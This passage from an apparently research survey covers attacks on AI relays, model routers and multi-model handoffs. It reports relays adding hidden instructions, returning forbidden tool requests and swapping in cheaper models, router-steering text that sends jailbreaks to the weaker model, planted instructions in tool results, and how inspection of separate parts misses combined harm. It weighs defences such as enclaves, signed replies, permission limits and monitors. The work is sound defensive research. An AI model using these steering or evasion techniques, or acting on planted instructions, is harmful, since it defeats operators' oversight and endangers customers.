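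In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent harmless requests about code and software set-up to 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 replies and confirmed no malicious additions. This result is compatible with the rate that Liu and colleagues found, 9 in 428, because at that rate a random sample of 20 relays would contain no offender about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose relays that have English websites and accept ordinary payment methods, and they sent isolated requests that might not set off a hidden trigger.

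Four relays returned requests to use a tool even though the customer's request had forbidden it. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and two relays counted 4,416. These two relays may have added hidden instructions before the question, which would make them unseen authors of the prefix, or they may have reported a false count. Another relay with a similar surplus charged the customer for the extra tokens.

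Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Hidden instructions could also cause such differences, so they don't prove that a relay swapped the model. In the second round of tests, though, one relay that charged the full price may have sent part of its traffic to an older model. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, and at other times answered the same question correctly.

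To find out how much swapping their test would miss, Wu and colleagues mixed answers from cheaper models into official ones. The table gives the share of simulated relays that the test flagged:

| Replies replaced | Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Astra | GPT-6 Luna in place of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 47% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
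| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are optimistic, because the team picked the test questions using the same cheap models. A relay that sent a quarter of its Astra traffic to Luna would almost always pass. The simulations didn't include a share as small as 1%.

### Outsiders who steer the router

An outsider who can't alter any component may still influence which one answers. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three aims for such an attack: to run up the operator's bill by sending easy questions to an expensive model, to spoil other people's answers by sending hard questions to a weak one, and to get a harmful request to the model least likely to refuse it.

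They tested four routers that choose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, two models that are now long out of date. Jailbreaks worked against GPT-4o 10% of the time and against Mixtral 76%. Each router normally sent half the prompts to each model. On the most vulnerable router, steering text raised Mixtral's share to 96%, and the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 43% to 73%. This is what the mix of models predicts:

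0.96 × 76% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 73%.

The added text therefore seems to have caused harm by changing which model answered, without making either model more compliant. The same kind of attack had no effect on another router. The most effective attack also required access to the router's scores, which outsiders don't normally have.

Hostile text can also arrive after a router has chosen a model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied agents that read a planted instruction in the result of a tool, such as a web search. On one standard set of tests, even a perfect router that picks one model per request would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

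Once a model has been chosen, safety depends partly on whether it recognises the planted instruction. Attackers who knew which model they faced could lower GPT-5.4's recognition rate by 19.6 points. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated what would happen if each recognised attack triggered a switch to a fallback model. Lower recognition increased the estimated harm with some fallback models and reduced it with others, presumably because some fallbacks would have handled the attack worse than the original model. An operator therefore has to test attack recognition together with the fallback model.

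### Is a coarse handoff safer because people can inspect it?

A person or a monitor can judge a whole reply, but nobody can judge the word "not" by itself. This suggests that an operator who doesn't fully trust a model should have it write whole replies or do whole tasks, and check each one.

Inspecting each part separately can miss harm that appears only when the parts are combined. Suppose one subagent lists the employees who work nights and another lists the doors without cameras. Each list looks like ordinary office work, but together they would help a burglar. Inspecting the combined result as well solves this for both token-level and response-level handoffs, unless no inspector has the combined result, for example because a customer gave the two jobs to different companies.

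A part that passes inspection can also influence the models that read it later. In the tests of inherited habits and goals described earlier, the inherited text was rarely harmful in itself, yet it changed what the next model did. With coarse handoff, the operator can try to limit this influence by passing on a summary instead of the full text. A trusted model has to write the summary, because an untrustworthy one could use it to influence its successor. Token-level switching doesn't allow a summary, because the next model must continue from the exact words of the unfinished sentence.

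An overseer can hold a reply to check it first, but a subagent given a whole task may have sent an email or spent money before anyone reads its report.

Yang and colleagues' results support coarse handoff only if someone checks the models' answers. Without a check, whole-reply routing suffered the most from a malicious model. When an outside model judged each member's first answers and excluded the lowest scorers, the groups that used routing or exchanged text recovered about 95% of their original performance on average. On the test of declining improper requests, they recovered 89%, and about 75% in the worst case. The team didn't try this defence with token-level averaging, and its malicious models didn't adapt to the check.

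### Defences at the handoff

Xie and colleagues defend against a dishonest relay by putting the part that handles readable text into an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The customer's software checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the code in the enclave and sends nothing until it matches the expected one. This design blocked all four types of attack they tried and added about six milliseconds per request.

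The fingerprint proves only which code is running, so someone still has to read the code to check that it is good. This is realistic because the trusted part has only 851 lines. The design assumes that the provider and the model are honest, and the relay's owner still chooses which account handles each request.

A provider can also protect its replies by signing them. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing only the parts that an agent will carry out, such as a command, because honest relays often reformat the rest and a signature on the whole reply would cause false alarms. Software on the customer's side checks the signature before the agent acts. In tests, it rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. Unlike the enclave, this scheme needs the provider's cooperation.

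A trusted switch also needs trustworthy information to make its decisions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing routing on instructions from the application and on verified facts, such as the type of account, and never letting a user's text relax the router's rules. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' detector filters prompts before they reach the router. It caught all the steering attacks they tested and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary prompts on average, but it may miss new attacks that look different.

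Limited permissions reduce the damage when these checks fail. A subagent that looks for flights doesn't need permission to pay for them. The customer's own software has to enforce the limit, since four of the relays Wu and colleagues tested returned tool requests that the customer had forbidden. Bhatti and Vaddina tried four policies that restrict an agent's actions and recorded no successful attacks on one shared set of cases. The models may have recognised those attacks anyway, so the policies may not fully explain the result.

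Authorship tags help the operator find and remove a bad component, provided that the component can't write its own tags. If a provider mixes several models, its signature on a reply proves which company sent the reply but not which model wrote a given word. Wu and colleagues want records to separate the provider's output from anything a relay changed later, and to include the permissions the customer set and any text added to the request.

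Tags don't reveal harm that arises from a combination, so the operator also needs a monitor on the combined output.

An attacker's easiest response to signatures and tags is to delete them. Luo and colleagues' software therefore records which connections normally carry signatures and treats a missing signature as a failure. The agent then stops instead of acting on an unsigned command.

If a system refuses whenever a record is missing, a logging fault could shut down a legitimate service, and an attacker who can delete records could do the same on purpose. When records are kept per token, one missing tag among 300 could block a reply that was otherwise in order. A sensible operator would decide how to handle a missing record based on the stakes. An answer about the capital of Peru can go out with a warning that its origin is uncertain, but a bank transfer should wait until someone has confirmed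 who ordered it.
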